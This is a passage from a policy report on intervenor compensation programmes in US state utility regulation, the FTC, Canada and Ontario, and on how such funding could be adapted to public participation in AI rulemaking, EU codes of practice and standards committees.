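The group then takes part in the case and logs its hours by task and issue. It has 60 days after the final decision to file its claim, with timesheets, according to *Intervenor Compensation Program*, the CPUC's guide for applicants.

The administrative law judge who runs the case next decides whether the group made a "substantial contribution". Under California law, this means the group substantially helped the commission because the decision adopted, at least in part, one of its factual or legal arguments or recommendations. The group must cite the pages of its own filings and the matching pages of the decision. Work that supplements another party's case can also count.

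The judge also checks the hours and the hourly rates. Rates depend on experience and may not exceed market rates for similar work. Intervenors receive half their normal rate for time spent preparing the claim and nothing for clerical work or meals. The commission should rule within 75 days. The utility usually pays the award and then recovers it from its customers.

### How much cash a group has to advance

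Small Business Utility Advocates went through all these steps in a rulemaking on whether customers could afford their bills. The group represents small firms, which have a commercial stake, so it is not strictly a public-interest participant, but the same rules apply to it. The rulemaking opened in July 2018, and the group joined in 2021 and filed its notice that October. The table is based on CPUC's *Decision Granting Compensation to Small Business Utility Advocates* (2026).

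| Year | Value of work claimed | Total claimed so far | Payment received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $2,900 | $2,900 | 0 |
| 2022 | $11,400 | $14,300 | 0 |
| 2023 | $15,200 | $29,500 | 0 |
| 2024 | $21,300 | $50,900 | 0 |
| 2025 | $23,000 | $73,900 | 0 |
| 2026 | $4,600 | $78,500 | $65,340 awarded in August |

The commission accepted every hourly rate but cut the hours, so the group received 83% of its claim, 58 months after its notice.

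The group had to find only part of this money itself, because an outside consultant and, from 2023, an outside law firm agreed to wait for payment and risk getting less. Their work came to about $35,500, or 45% of the claim. A group whose experts expected monthly payment would have had to find money for the whole claim.

The claim covered only 107 hours of work on the case, at an average of $689 an hour. This rate is about ten times the hourly salary assumed earlier for a European specialist, because the commission pays what experienced lawyers and consultants charge. Nonprofit staff usually earn less, so the difference probably helps groups cover office costs, hours the commission rejects and the long wait for payment.

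Hiring a permanent specialist takes more cash. The head of one frequent intervenor told Westbrook and colleagues that about 30 months pass on average between the opening of a case and payment, so a new lawyer brings in nothing during that time. If that lawyer cost $125,000 a year, the organisation would spend $312,500 before the first payment. Some groups borrow at 9% to 10%, and at those rates, borrowing this sum gradually over the 30 months would cost about $37,000 in interest.

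The commission pays interest only from the 75th day after a claim, and at a far lower rate. On one late award of $318,000, the commission's accountants mistakenly paid $22,100 in interest, when the state auditor calculated that the correct amount was $560. Other groups have found lenders who share the risk. The Center for Biological Diversity paid for its part in a three-year power-line case with two loans that it had to repay out of any award.

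A case can also end without a final decision. AT&T withdrew its plan to buy T-Mobile in 2011 while the CPUC was still reviewing it. The commission paid the intervenors anyway, and AT&T sued. In 2016 a state appeal court held that groups could still be paid, but only for contributions to orders or rulings the commission had already made. In 2018 the court criticised the commission again for not linking the payments to such contributions. A group can therefore do years of competent work and lose most of its claim because the company withdraws.

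In 1998 the California Public Utilities Commission proposed that, if the legislature agreed, it would make regular payments during a case to groups that worked on issues it had chosen and kept to a budget. In 2026 California still waited until after the decision to pay groups.

### Who pays when a rule covers a whole industry

In a price case, the obvious company to charge for intervenors' costs is the one that asked for the increase. An industry-wide rulemaking may affect dozens of companies, some of which never take part. California used to charge only the large utilities that participated. In 1998 the commission extended the charge to every participating utility and proposed including those that participated only through a trade association. One association objected that it would have to reveal its members, and TURN worried about having to collect scores of tiny cheques.

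The CPUC dropped that proposal and settled the matter in its *Interim Opinion on Payment of Intervenor Compensation Awards* (January 2000). In rulemakings that name no particular companies, all regulated utilities in the affected industry now pay, whether or not they take part. The commission sets aside part of the annual fee it already collects from them to pay the awards. It keeps separate accounts for each industry, so water companies do not pay for telephone cases.

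This meant that a company could no longer avoid the cost by staying out of a rulemaking and leaving it to competitors that took part, and nobody had to disclose membership lists. The commission admitted that the charge was a "hidden tax", as it had called the idea two years earlier. It had also feared that a fixed yearly budget would limit its awards, and it kept the older method in reserve in case the fund ran out. Awards in such rulemakings had averaged $749,363 a year from 1993 to 1998, only about 1.25% of the fees.

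Minnesota has no fund for paying intervenors, so when a case involves several utilities, the commission divides each award among them by revenue and each utility sends its own payment. The smallest cheque so far was for $4.23, according to the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission's *Report to the Legislature* (2026).

### Grants before the work, and caps after it

| State | When a group learns what it can get | Who decides | Main limits |
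|---|---|---|---|
| California | After the final decision | The commission | No cap |
| Michigan | Before the work | An independent board | About $2.1 million a year for all groups |
| Wisconsin | During the case, sometimes months in | The commissioners | $542,500 for all groups in the 2022 fiscal year, plus a separate grant to one group |
| Minnesota | After the final order | The commission, or one commissioner if nobody objects | Caps per group and per utility |

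Michigan has had a standing fund since 1982. Utilities pay into it according to their size, and a five-member board appointed by the governor awards the grants. Because the board makes the awards, intervenors do not have to please the commission they argue before. Board members may not have recent financial ties to utilities or belong to groups that are applying. The board reimburses up to 85% of a grantee's budget as the grantee submits receipts, and pays the last 15% after approving a final report. Grantees still pay some bills upfront, but they wait weeks or months for repayment instead of years and know their budget from the start. The grants have grown from $750,000 a year in the NARUC review to $2.1 million.

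Wisconsin's legislature authorises the spending, and the commission recovers most of the cost through charges on utilities. Groups apply early in a case, the commissioners promise an amount, and the group receives the money when it submits its costs. Advocates told Westbrook and colleagues that late approvals made it hard to hire experts in time. They also said that commissioners' politics had affected whether environmental groups counted as representing the public.

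Since 2021 Wisconsin has also offered up to $900,000 to a single consumer organisation, the Citizens Utility Board, for its work on cases. This resembles the EU's support for named finance groups. This kind of funding supports permanent staff better than a grant for one case does, but other groups must compete for a smaller pool of money.

Like California, Minnesota pays groups afterwards, but it limits the amounts. Under a 2023 law, a group can receive up to $75,000 for a contested case, which is a trial-like proceeding. If a proceeding lasts more than 12 months, the cap is $50,000 per calendar year, so a group could in principle claim $250,000 over a five-year case. Each utility's total payments are also capped at between $100,000 and $1.25 million a year, depending on its revenue.

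These limits have hardly mattered so far. The commission awarded $124,318 to four groups in 2024, $20,207 to two in 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026. Two of the 2024 recipients had never received such money before. The commission thinks claims fell partly because no big rate case finished in that period, and it expected more claims after a decision in a case involving Xcel Energy, the state's largest payer. The law expires in July 2030, so a group could find itself back under the older, narrower rules halfway through a long case.

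### What the evaluations measured

The state auditor examined all 337 of California's decisions on claims from 2008 to 2012, and 20 of them in detail. Groups had claimed $30.4 million and received $25.5 million. The commission paid 18% of claims in full, reduced 80% and rejected 2%. The auditor found that the commission checked eligibility and hours carefully, and that the programme had brought in a wide range of interests, from disabled customers to residents worried about a single road.

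The audit mainly examined administration. For the effect on prices, the auditor quoted the commission's own decisions. In one, the commission credited a group with saving customers about $354 million and paid it $784,000. The auditor did not recalculate such savings, and the 20 cases it reviewed in detail were not a random sample.

Michigan's board also publishes savings for each case. Westbrook and colleagues reproduce its 2024 list, which totals about $598 million. But three cases appear twice, each time with the full amount, because two groups worked on each of two cases and one group had two grants for the third. Counting each case once gives about $454 million. Crediting intervenors with all of that assumes the commission would not have cut the increases on its own or because of Michigan's attorney general, whose consumer work draws on the same fund. The grants that year came to $2.1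 million, so they would have paid for themselves if intervenors had caused one dollar in 200 of the savings.

The 2021 NARUC review listed the rules in 16 states and noted that neither California nor Minnesota used any measure of success. Only three states approved money in advance at the time. Westbrook and colleagues report that seven of the thirteen active programmes now do so, and three more offer early payments in special cases. Maine moved its funding decision to the start of proceedings because nobody had applied under the old system, but only one group had received money by May 2026.

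Westbrook and colleagues wrote for the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a campaign group, and Gridworks, which works on energy policy. They drew on interviews, surveys and focus groups with more than 64 regulators and advocates, and examined six states in detail: California, Illinois, Indiana, Massachusetts, Michigan and Washington. They kept the answers anonymous, and some participants had volunteered to take part. These methods are good for finding out where a programme frustrates its users, but they can't show how decisions would have differed without the money.

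EDF also has a direct interest in the subject. In December 2025 it had a $37,883 claim pending in California, according to CPUC's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2025). The report still describes problems. One interviewee liked the variety of views intervenors brought but said those who did not know the process slowed everything down.

The six cases suggest that a program's design can matter more than the fund's size. Indiana's trust, which began with $3 million from a legal settlement in 1997, pays experts' bills within 30 days but publishes little about its awards. Massachusetts began accepting applications in July 2026 and can pay up to 20% of a grant in advance. Washington is the only state where the interviewees knew of a Native American tribe that had received funding.

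### Does the money keep experts in post?

TURN is the best test because it has used California's programme longer and more heavily than almost any other group. From 2008 to 2012 it won 124 awards worth $12.7 million, half of all the money the commission granted. In its 2011–12 financial year, awards made up 89% of its revenue.

TURN's income was also steady, between $2.4 million and $2.8 million in each of the five years. The group with the second-largest total, the Utility Consumers' Action Network, received $2.2 million in 2009 and $50,000 in 2012. TURN's income was steadier mostly because it had more cases. It received about two awards a month, so a delay in one hardly affected the payroll. The other group received 22 awards in five years, and a single case brought in $1.1 million.

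In CPUC's *Decision Granting Compensation to The Utility Reform Network* (2026), the programme paid for both a lawyer's knowledge of an earlier case and the training of a possible successor. PG&E had asked for more than $3 billion of extra spending to connect new customers. TURN put two senior staff lawyers on the case, one of them as an expert witness, and hired an outside consultant. A managing lawyer who had handled PG&E's previous request stepped in at the start, when the team was short of time, because she already knew the earlier decision. A junior fellow drafted the notice of intent, and TURN claimed more hours than usual for that task because the fellow was still learning. The commission paid TURN's entire claim of $289,380, including those hours.

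The decision also records TURN's influence on the result. TURN proposed that only projects with completed applications by 1 August 2026 should count towards that year's limit. PG&E opposed this, but the commission agreed with TURN, and this removed 4,660 projects and $510 million. TURN cautioned that the real saving was hard to estimate because PG&E might not have spent up to the limit. Public-interest groups in the EU's code of practice had no comparable record of whose arguments had led to which clause.

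There is less evidence on how long individuals stay. A résumé published by Synapse Energy Economics, a consultancy, shows that one energy expert worked at TURN from February 2015 to May 2022 before moving to Synapse. Those 87 months are one month longer than the period from JTC 21's first day to the last of the AI Act's high-risk rules. One career is weak evidence about the rest of the staff, and people may stay at TURN because they like the work. But TURN gets nearly nine-tenths of its revenue from these awards and could hardly have employed so many specialists without them.

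TURN still has to wait for its awards. In July 2026 it won $188,148 in a case that had opened in January 2023, and in August it won $288,273 in a case from May 2022. It can manage these delays because it keeps receiving money from older claims, which a new group would not have.

### The objections

Critics point out that customers pay for intervenors whether or not they agree with them, but customers also pay for the utility's lawyers and experts. California's awards averaged $5.1 million a year over the five years the auditor reviewed, or about 13 cents for each of the state's 38 million people. The objection is stronger when an intervenor's work doesn't affect the result.

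Complaints about delay are harder to answer. The auditor found that California had decided only 6% of claims on time and that 30% were more than six months late. Officials blamed judges' other deadlines and claims that arrived in bunches, but the auditor did not think this fully explained the delays, which have continued. On 3 August 2026 the Green Power Institute, a renewable-energy programme, still had at least five claims pending from between November 2024 and February 2025, according to CPUC's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026). Together they were worth about $770,000, more than the institute had received in the five years the audit covered.

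Illinois has a stronger safeguard against delay than California's modest interest payments. An outside administrator reviews each claim, and the administrator's recommendation takes effect automatically if the commission misses its deadline without opening an investigation.

Paying only for successful arguments may also teach groups to tell the regulator what it already thinks. Illinois tried a strict version in 2021, when it let the commission pay a group only after adopting a material recommendation from that group on a significant issue. Intervenors told Westbrook and colleagues that this discouraged new or risky arguments. Few groups applied, and in 2025 the state paid out $468,730 while the fund held more than $6 million. Since June 2026, groups in Illinois have qualified unless the commission finds their participation immaterial.

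California's test seems to do less harm. The commission rejected Small Business Utility Advocates' main request, a measure of what small firms could afford, but still found that the group had made a substantial contribution, partly because the utilities now publish sample bills for small firms. In the 20 claims the auditor studied closely, the commission cut $131,000 for lack of contribution, about 2% of the $6.1 million claimed. These figures exclude groups that expected to lose and never took part. In 1998 the commission considered paying for any effort made in good faith, but decided this would make the test meaningless. Some interviewees said that judges applied the current test inconsistently.

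The money also goes mostly to the same organisations. Ten groups received 84% of California's awards in the period the auditor reviewed. In the state's separate programme for insurance cases, Consumer Watchdog alone received almost 97% of the money in 2025, according to Araullo's *Consumer Watchdog received 97% of California intervenor fees in 2025, data shows*. The group said that its payments covered work going back to 2021 and that the difficulty of getting paid kept others out, according to Insurance Journal's *Consumer Group Got $1.4M Intervening in California Rate Filings, CDI Says* (2026).

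Regular intervenors are useful because they know the procedure, the company's accounts and the bargains struck in earlier cases, so some concentration helps keep expertise in place. It becomes a problem when nobody else can enter, and California's long wait for payment makes entry difficult. Michigan pays much sooner, yet its 2024 grants went to only five organisations, so faster payment alone may not bring in many new groups. Westbrook and colleagues recommend providing money along with help in finding lawyers and learning the procedure.

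## What happened when other regulators paid people to take part?

Regulators that paid people to take part usually got competent work from them, but political attacks or weak legal foundations ended several of the programmes within a few years. The closest precedent for AI rulemaking is the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. From 1975 it paid consumer groups and others to help it write rules for whole industries, such as funeral homes and used-car dealers.

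### How the Federal Trade Commission paid groups

The Magnuson-Moss Act (Public Law 93-637, 1975) confirmed and extended the FTC's power to write industry-wide rules. It also required formal hearings, at which participants could cross-examine each other's witnesses and file rebuttals. Some legislators reportedly feared that consumer groups could not afford such hearings, so they added a clause, which the FTC had not requested, that let the agency pay for lawyers, expert witnesses and other costs.

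An applicant qualified for payment only if it represented an interest that nobody else would represent adequately, the FTC needed that interest represented to reach a fair decision, and the applicant could not afford to take part effectively.

The FTC applied the last condition loosely. Four environmental groups with combined budgets of more than $10 million got money after explaining that they had deficits or had cut their spending. A group could also qualify if its side had a large total stake divided among many people, the situation Olson described. The FTC turned down only two applicants on the grounds that they could pay for themselves.

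Congress initially appropriated $1 million for the FTC's programme, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Agency Funding of Indigent Public Interest Intervenors in Administrative Proceedings*. By the end of January 1979 the FTC had approved about $1.8 million for 17 rulemakings, ranging from $2,070 for a rule on prescription drugs to $325,690 for one on advertising to children. These figures come from Barry Boyer, a law professor who studied the programme for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. His *Funding Public Participation in Agency Proceedings* (1980) gives the fullest account of the programme.

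Lawyers' fees took 37% of the money, or about $39,000 per rulemaking. At the FTC's top rate of $42 an hour, that would buy about 940 hours, close to the 960 hours estimated earlier for following one AI standard. Most lawyers probably charged less, so the actual hours were probably higher. The FTC reimbursed a group's staff lawyers only for their actual salaries, while California pays market rates.

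The FTC could pay in advance, but it usually committed money for one stage at a time. A group applied for money for the hearings, then for rebuttals, then for comments on the final staff report. This let the FTC drop a group that had done poor work. But groups could not be sure of keeping their lawyers until the end, and some reported cash-flow problems when payments came late.

### Who received the money

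From 1975 to early 1979 the FTC made 77 awards to 30 groups, 14 of them from California or Washington, D.C. Eight groups received about two-thirds of the money.

| Group | Rulemakings | Amount approved |
|---|---|---|
| California Citizen Action Group | 6 | $221,000 |
| Americans for Democratic Action, Consumer Affairs Committee | 6 | $191,000 |
| Council on Children, Media and Merchandising | 4 | $187,000 |
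| National Consumer Law Center | 3 | $138,000 |
| National Council of Senior Citizens | 4 | $128,000 |
| Consumers Union, West Coast office | 2 | $122,000 |
| National Consumers Congress, later National Consumers League | 3 | $109,000 |
| Consumer Action, San Francisco | 4 | $108,000 |

Some of these groups were tiny. The Consumer Affairs Committee had run on about $2,000 a year before it started applying for funding. It hired a Washington law firm that also represented other funded groups and worked on nine of the rulemakings. The Council on Children had 14 people and was, by one description, virtually the alter ego of its founder, Robert Choate. In such cases the expertise belonged to a law firm or to one person, and the group may have done little more than pass on the money.

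Experience also helped applicants. The FTC approved 35 of the 42 applications from the ten groups that applied in three or more rulemakings. These groups knew how to write an application, and the FTC was familiar with their work. The pool was also small. Boyer cites estimates of fewer than a hundred private consumer advocacy organisations in the country, many of them short-lived.

Trade associations could get money too. The FTC approved about $84,000 for a society of hearing-aid dealers, but the society could not use $34,000 of it because it had raised money from its own members.

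### Keeping one group in the room

At first the FTC often paid different local groups to attend hearings in different cities. The groups' lawyers soon complained that they could not question a witness about testimony from an earlier city, or rebut evidence they had never heard. Two groups argued in a joint application that no industry organisation would change lawyers halfway through. The officials who ran the hearings agreed, and the FTC moved towards paying one consumer representative for the whole proceeding.

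Some consumer groups objected that small local organisations could not attend every hearing and would go unheard. They were probably right, and the policy helps explain why so few groups received so much of the money. But continuity mattered late in the process. In the funeral home and hearing aid rulemakings, the FTC lawyers who had worked on the original proposals left after the hearings, and their successors recommended substantial cuts. A funded group that had sat through the hearings could defend the original text, whereas Boyer thought it virtually impossible for a newcomer to master the record in time. The FTC proposed the funeral rule in 1975, but it did not take effect until 1984.

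Two groups that had taken part more than once said they would not do so again, partly because the work had disrupted their normal operations and threatened their fundraising. Money for a specific proceeding does not help an organisation much if earning it means neglecting its other work.

### What Boyer's evaluation found

Boyer examined seven of the early rulemakings in detail. The researchers watched hearings, interviewed participants and officials, and sent questionnaires to witnesses, about two-thirds of whom replied.

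Funded groups could not have changed the balance of witnesses much. Of about 1,000 witnesses, 11% were individual consumers and 7% spoke for consumer groups. Only 6% of those who answered the questionnaire expected a consumer group to cover their costs, and FTC staff paid for more than twice as many. Almost all the witnesses funded by consumer groups or FTC staff supported the proposed rules.

The groups' lawyers made more difference. They cross-examined industry witnesses and were often more experienced than the FTC's lawyers. In the two rulemakings that reached oral argument before the commissioners, seven consumer representatives and nine industry representatives spoke. The groups were much weaker before the hearings, when participants argued over which issues to examine. Industry filed 104 of the 107 motions at that stage, and consumer groups filed two.

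The funded groups also had far fewer resources than the agency. FTC staff recorded 21,000 hours on the food advertising rule, which Boyer valued at $630,000, while the groups received about $46,000 for lawyers. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the staff also had to investigate the industry and write the reports.

Opinions of the groups' work ranged from "terrific" to "fairly worthless". Commissioners were generally enthusiastic, while some FTC staff thought the consumer lawyers' questioning added little to their own. Boyer concluded that funded participants generally performed as competently as unfunded ones, though this rests on the judgments of officials and researchers rather than a blind test.

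Boyer could not tell whether the groups had changed the rules, because only one of the seven rules had reached a final decision when data collection ended and other participants often wanted the same changes. The study's cut-off also left out most of the children's advertising rulemaking, which was the largest and most controversial.

The funded groups sometimes disagreed with the FTC and with each other. One rule would have removed state bans on advertising the price of eyeglasses. The California Citizen Action Group surveyed consumers and supported the rule. San Francisco Consumer Action studied Arizona, where such advertising was already legal, found hardly any, and warned that the rule might be worse than having no rule. A third funded group then attacked the San Francisco witness's credibility. A single consumer representative would probably not have given the commissioners all this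 evidence.

### The backlash

By 1979 business groups were fighting the FTC's rules in Congress, and the payments were easy to attack. The US Chamber of Commerce accused the agency of using taxpayers' money to "stack the record". *Kept Critics* (1981), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, reported that supporters of more regulation had received 95% of the money paid out between November 1978 and May 1979. Senator John Danforth complained that more than half the money had gone to groups in San Francisco and Washington.

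The figures fairly described where the money went, but they did not show that the programme was failing. Congress had created it because industry already dominated the hearings, so money meant to correct the imbalance would naturally go mostly to the other side. FTC officials also said that most recipients had opposed the staff's proposals in some way. Michael Pertschuk, the FTC's chairman, pointed out that businesses could deduct their own costs of taking part from their taxable income.

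The critics had a stronger argument about who chose the recipients. Until 1978, the FTC bureau that drafted and defended the proposed rules made the decisions. Boyer found little evidence that staff lawyers controlled the awards, but in the early years many groups could learn about the money only from those lawyers. Two applicants in the funeral rulemaking believed they had lost out because they would not support the staff's position. Pertschuk admitted that some former staff had carried on a "vendetta" against certain industries, which made the payments harder to defend.

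Administrative delays made matters worse. The FTC did not publish detailed criteria until 1977 or complete its first audit until spring 1978. Some groups then had to justify their spending under standards nobody had explained to them. ACUS recommended that the FTC let the public comment on its funding guidelines and mention the funding when announcing each rulemaking.

Congress kept the programme in 1980 but limited each recipient to $75,000 per rulemaking and $50,000 a year. It also reserved a quarter of the money for the businesses a rule would regulate. Legal costs had exceeded $50,000 in 11 of the 17 rulemakings, though groups usually incurred them over several years. Boyer expected the caps to make groups choose between keeping a lawyer throughout and paying for research. The caps could also raise total costs, because each additional group would have to learn the same record.

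The FTC then wrote fewer new rules, and the programme faded in the 1980s. Congress removed the payment clause from the law in 1994. Groups had about five years of relatively generous funding, less time than the funeral rulemaking alone took.

### Can an agency pay without a law that says so?

Most federal agencies had no clause like the FTC's, but some began paying participants in the 1970s. Tobias, in *Great Expectations and Mismatched Compensation*, counts 14 agencies that experimented with these payments.

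The courts had already ruled that, without a specific law, neither a court nor an agency could make one party pay another's costs. Federal agencies therefore could not copy state utility commissions, which charge the company. But the head of the federal audit office, now called the GAO, thought an agency could spend its own money on participants' costs if this was necessary to hear a case fully and fairly.

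The test case concerned a power line in Greene County, New York. In 1971 the county's planning board and others asked either the Federal Power Commission or the utility proposing the line to cover their costs. The commission said it had no authority to pay. The full Second Circuit agreed in *Greene County Planning Board v. Federal Power Commission* (1977), holding that payment required permission from Congress.

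The Justice Department told other agencies that the ruling did not bind them. A year later a district court found that the Agriculture Department could pay for a consumer group's study without express authority. Environmental Law Reporter's *Funding Public Participation in Administrative Proceedings* (1978) called the question one of the most controversial in administrative law.

In 1979 the Food and Drug Administration set aside $250,000 to pay participants. A conservative law foundation sued, and the Fourth Circuit held in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Goyan* (1981) that the agency could not make such payments without authority from Congress. Two appeals courts had now ruled this way, so paying participants without a clear statute was a serious risk for an agency.

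GAO decided that, even under the permissive view, an agency needed statutory authority to pay intervenors in advance. An agency relying on implied powers could promise the money but could not pay it until the group had done the work, which was a drawback for small groups. Some agencies barely used the powers they claimed. The Energy Department, for example, had funded intervenors in only three cases when GAO reviewed it in 1978.

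The Consumer Product Safety Commission's rule *Contributions to Costs of Participants in Development of Consumer Product Safety Standards* lets the commission contribute to the costs of people who help draft safety standards but cannot otherwise afford to. The commission can cap the total for each proceeding and each person, and it pays only approved costs, against itemised claims.

### Canada's three methods

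Canada pays participants under several laws, and the method depends on the regulator. For large projects such as mines and pipelines, the Impact Assessment Act of 2019 requires the federal assessment agency to run a participant funding programme. The agency announces a sum for each assessment. Groups apply before they start work, so they know their budget in advance.

Groups that take part in Canadian telecoms proceedings are paid afterwards. The Telecommunications Act lets the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC) order companies to pay a participant's costs. The CRTC asks whether the participant represented subscribers with an interest in the outcome, helped it understand the issues better, and behaved responsibly. This test is easier to pass than California's because a participant can be paid for a useful argument even if the CRTC rejects it.

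For many years, broadcasting law gave the CRTC no such power. The Broadcasting Participation Fund filled the gap, starting in 2012 with about C$3 million that the telecoms company Bell had promised when it bought the CTV television network. With a fund like this, groups don't have to persuade a government to pay, but the fund needs money from another merger or some other source when it runs low.

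The experience of the Public Interest Advocacy Centre (PIAC), an Ottawa consumer group founded in 1976, shows the weakness of paying groups only after they take part. PIAC works on many CRTC proceedings, relies heavily on cost awards, and has complained publicly that slow decisions put its future at risk. Like California's intervenors, it has to cover its salaries while it waits for each award.

### Ontario's experiment with paying first

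Ontario tried to solve this problem with its Intervenor Funding Project Act of 1988, which covered hearings before the province's energy and environmental assessment boards. A separate panel decided on funding before the hearing started, and the company or public body proposing the project had to pay it. Groups had to show that they represented a distinct interest, lacked the money to take part, had tried to raise funds elsewhere and had a clear plan for spending the award. The panel also considered whether they had tried to work with similar groups.

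The law was a pilot with an expiry date. The province extended it, but a new government let it lapse in 1996.

The effect of losing advance funding is hard to isolate because Ontario also rewrote its environmental assessment law in 1996. The new law gave the minister more control over what went to a hearing, and hearings became rarer, so a fall in the number of intervenors could have come from either change. The energy board is a better comparison because it kept hearing cases and could still order companies to pay costs afterwards. No published study seems to track the same groups through the change.

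### The federal energy office that waited four decades

In 1978, a year after the Greene County ruling, Congress gave the Federal Power Commission's successor, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the authority the court had found missing. The law let FERC pay intervenors who contributed substantially to a decision and would otherwise face significant hardship. It also provided for an Office of Public Participation, which FERC did not open until 2021, after Congress had pressed it to act.

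The office helps people follow cases and file comments, but the power to pay them appears to remain unused. One obstacle is a 1992 spending law that bars the use of federal energy and water budgets, which include FERC's, to pay intervenors. Lawyers can argue about whether the law applies to an agency that recovers its costs from the companies it regulates, but FERC would be taking a legal risk if it paid intervenors.

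This history fits the argument in Jacobs (2024), a law review article on energy regulation, that modest efforts to widen participation can succeed but more ambitious ones generally falter. Jacobs attributes this to unavoidable trade-offs with other aims, such as expertise and effectiveness. But 13 states pay intervenors in the same field, so its complexity alone cannot explain why FERC does not.

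### Why some programmes lasted

Express legal authority protected programmes from the courts, but it did not protect the FTC's programme from Congress. Many legislators were angry about the FTC's rules at the time, and they could cut its payments to participants because the money came out of a budget they voted on every year. Regulated companies pay for California's awards and Canada's telecoms awards, so opponents there have to change the law.

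Company money was not enough to sustain Ontario's scheme, because opponents only had to wait for the law to expire. An expiry date makes a new scheme easier to pass and forces somebody to check whether it works, but it suits a short trial better than a rulemaking that may continue after the funding law expires.

The benefit of an independent funding body is less clear. Boyer thought independence might be more symbolic than practical, because outsiders would still need the agency's staff to tell them which evidence was missing. Enough trained staff and clear criteria mattered more for the quality of decisions. But the fight over the FTC was partly about appearances, and a body like Michigan's grant board would have made it harder to accuse the agency of paying its friends.

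The FTC's eligibility test was also hard to defend in public. A consumer group whose members each had a few dollars at stake could get funding, while an association of small shops at risk of going out of business might not, because its members had a strong incentive to pay for their own participation. Olson's theory supports that result, but it was unlikely to seem fair to a senator who heard from the shopkeepers.

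The FTC had no good answer when legislators asked what the money had achieved. It could list the recipients and their cities, so the debate was about those. Unlike California's commission, which has to record which argument changed which clause when it pays a claim, the FTC did not have to keep such a record.

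## How could intervenor funding be adapted to AI rules?

Intervenor funding would transfer most easily to agency rulemaking and, with some changes, to the EU's codes of practice. It is a poor fit for standards committees because nobody there can publicly judge who contributed what. In all three settings, lawmakers would have to act before anyone could make AI companies pay.

### Three venues compared

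An intervenor funding programme for utility regulation depends on four conditions. The regulator admits groups as parties, so it knows whom it might pay. It writes a decision that shows whose arguments it used. It regulates companies it can charge, and a law lets it charge them.

| | Agency rulemaking | Code of practice | Standards committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status to attach money to | None, since anyone can comment, but the agency could select applicants | Approved participant | Seat through a national body or a European organisation |
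| Someone able to judge contribution | Yes, the agency | Partly, the chairs | Hardly anyone |
| Industry to charge | Companies the rule covers | Model providers, few and mostly large | AI suppliers of every size |
| Legal basis | Needs an express law in the US | None for a charge, though EU grants are possible | EU grants only |

A US agency comes closest to the utility commissions that use intervenor funding. It lacks their trial-like record, but it has to answer the significant comments on its proposals, so it knows which ones helped. An AI agency could use Minnesota's test, under which, according to Westbrook and colleagues, participants receive funding if the commission found their participation useful and seriously considered it. A comment can pass this test even if the agency rejects it.

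For codes of practice, the AI Office already keeps a list of approved organisations. The chairs would have to record which submissions from funded groups they used, instead of crediting "stakeholders" in general. Any charge should fall on all large model providers, because if only signatories paid, a company could save money by refusing to sign.

In a standards committee, the companies that public-interest groups argue with would help judge the groups' contribution. The groups would also be paid very little if funding depended on results. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC recalled that six years of work on one standard changed a single line, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023). The trade union confederation ETUC commented on a 60-page standard and found its suggestions in one footnote. David Filip, who takes part in JTC 21, said even industry experts were lucky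 to see one to three of their lines survive. A single line may be worth six years' work if it defines bias, but payment based on the number of lines changed would not reflect its importance.

### Where the utility model breaks down

Utilities can pass intervenors' costs on to customers who have no other supplier. A model provider's customers can switch, so it would have to absorb the charge or raise prices and risk losing business. If every large provider paid, none would gain an advantage over the others, but smaller rivals would.

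The justification for funding also changes, because someone who dislikes a chatbot can try another. The case is strongest for people affected by an AI system that somebody else bought, such as job applicants, who can't choose which hiring tool an employer uses.

Standards committees keep written records. After a draft comes back from enquiry, the experts negotiate and resolve the proposed changes. But the working documents are confidential, so a funder would need an assessor who could read them under the same rules. The assessor could check that a group attended, commented on the relevant clauses and gave reasons, without considering whether the committee accepted its proposals.

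A utility case has one regulator, but the same question about testing for bias could come up in JTC 21, the international committee SC 42, Commission guidelines and a Californian rule. Each regulator would want to pay only for work in its own proceeding, so nobody would pay for following SC 42, even though CEN and CENELEC can adopt its texts. A group might also bill two regulators for the same study. It would be simpler to pay for a specialist's time across all these venues and require the group to declare its other grants.

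Groups also need a specialist in place before a draft appears, because AI rules can move quickly. Participants had 14 days to comment on the first draft of the general-purpose code, so a funder that took applications for each draft would approve the money after the deadline. In Congress, only seven weeks passed between the discussion draft of the Great American AI Act and the introduction of its core as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

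### What reformers have proposed

While Parliament and Council were still negotiating the AI Act, the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed adding categories such as privacy, fair elections and education to the Annex III list. Under the current list, it argued, environmental groups have a stronger claim to a say on AI in schools than students do. It also proposed more StandICT grants for people from civil society, and a central hub to train newcomers and represent groups that could not attend every meeting. Some national consumer groups had lost their good standing in standards bodies, and with it their influence, because they missed meetings. Money alone does not solve that problem, but such a hub would help.

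The Institute did not expect participation to settle the political questions. The experts it interviewed said JTC 21 avoided deciding what an "appropriate level of accuracy" was. James Davenport, who represented the British Standards Institution in JTC 21, pointed out that no British or EU law specified how a hiring tool should balance men and women on a shortlist. He thought bringing in civil society groups to interpret the Act would not help without such a definition. The Institute therefore also suggested that the Commission write its own specifications where standards fell short, and that the EU create a benchmarking institute. It interviewed only a few people, but their point matters for funding because a specialist can achieve more where somebody has the authority to decide these questions.

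In *For a 'Standardisation Governance Act'* (2024), a paper on rewriting the EU's standardisation law, ANEC and the consumer federation BEUC came closer to intervenor funding. They suggested that member states explore ways for industry to pay indirectly for civil society's participation in national standards bodies, for example through a common fund. They did not say which companies should pay or how much.

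Their plan for choosing the groups was more developed. In each request for standards, the Commission would list civil society organisations with relevant expertise, and these would get free, direct access to the drafting. The groups would have to be non-profit, independent of industry, and active in the work, attending meetings and writing comments. Judging groups by their effort suits a committee better than judging them by results, as California does. ANEC and BEUC wanted public money to pay for the experts at European level. They argued for pooling expertise there because few people understand AI, know how standards work and want to represent consumers, all three.

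The Commission's October 2026 proposal would strengthen the duty to include civil society but would not make industry pay for it. No detailed plan to charge AI companies for public participation seems to have appeared since 2024.

### The American bills

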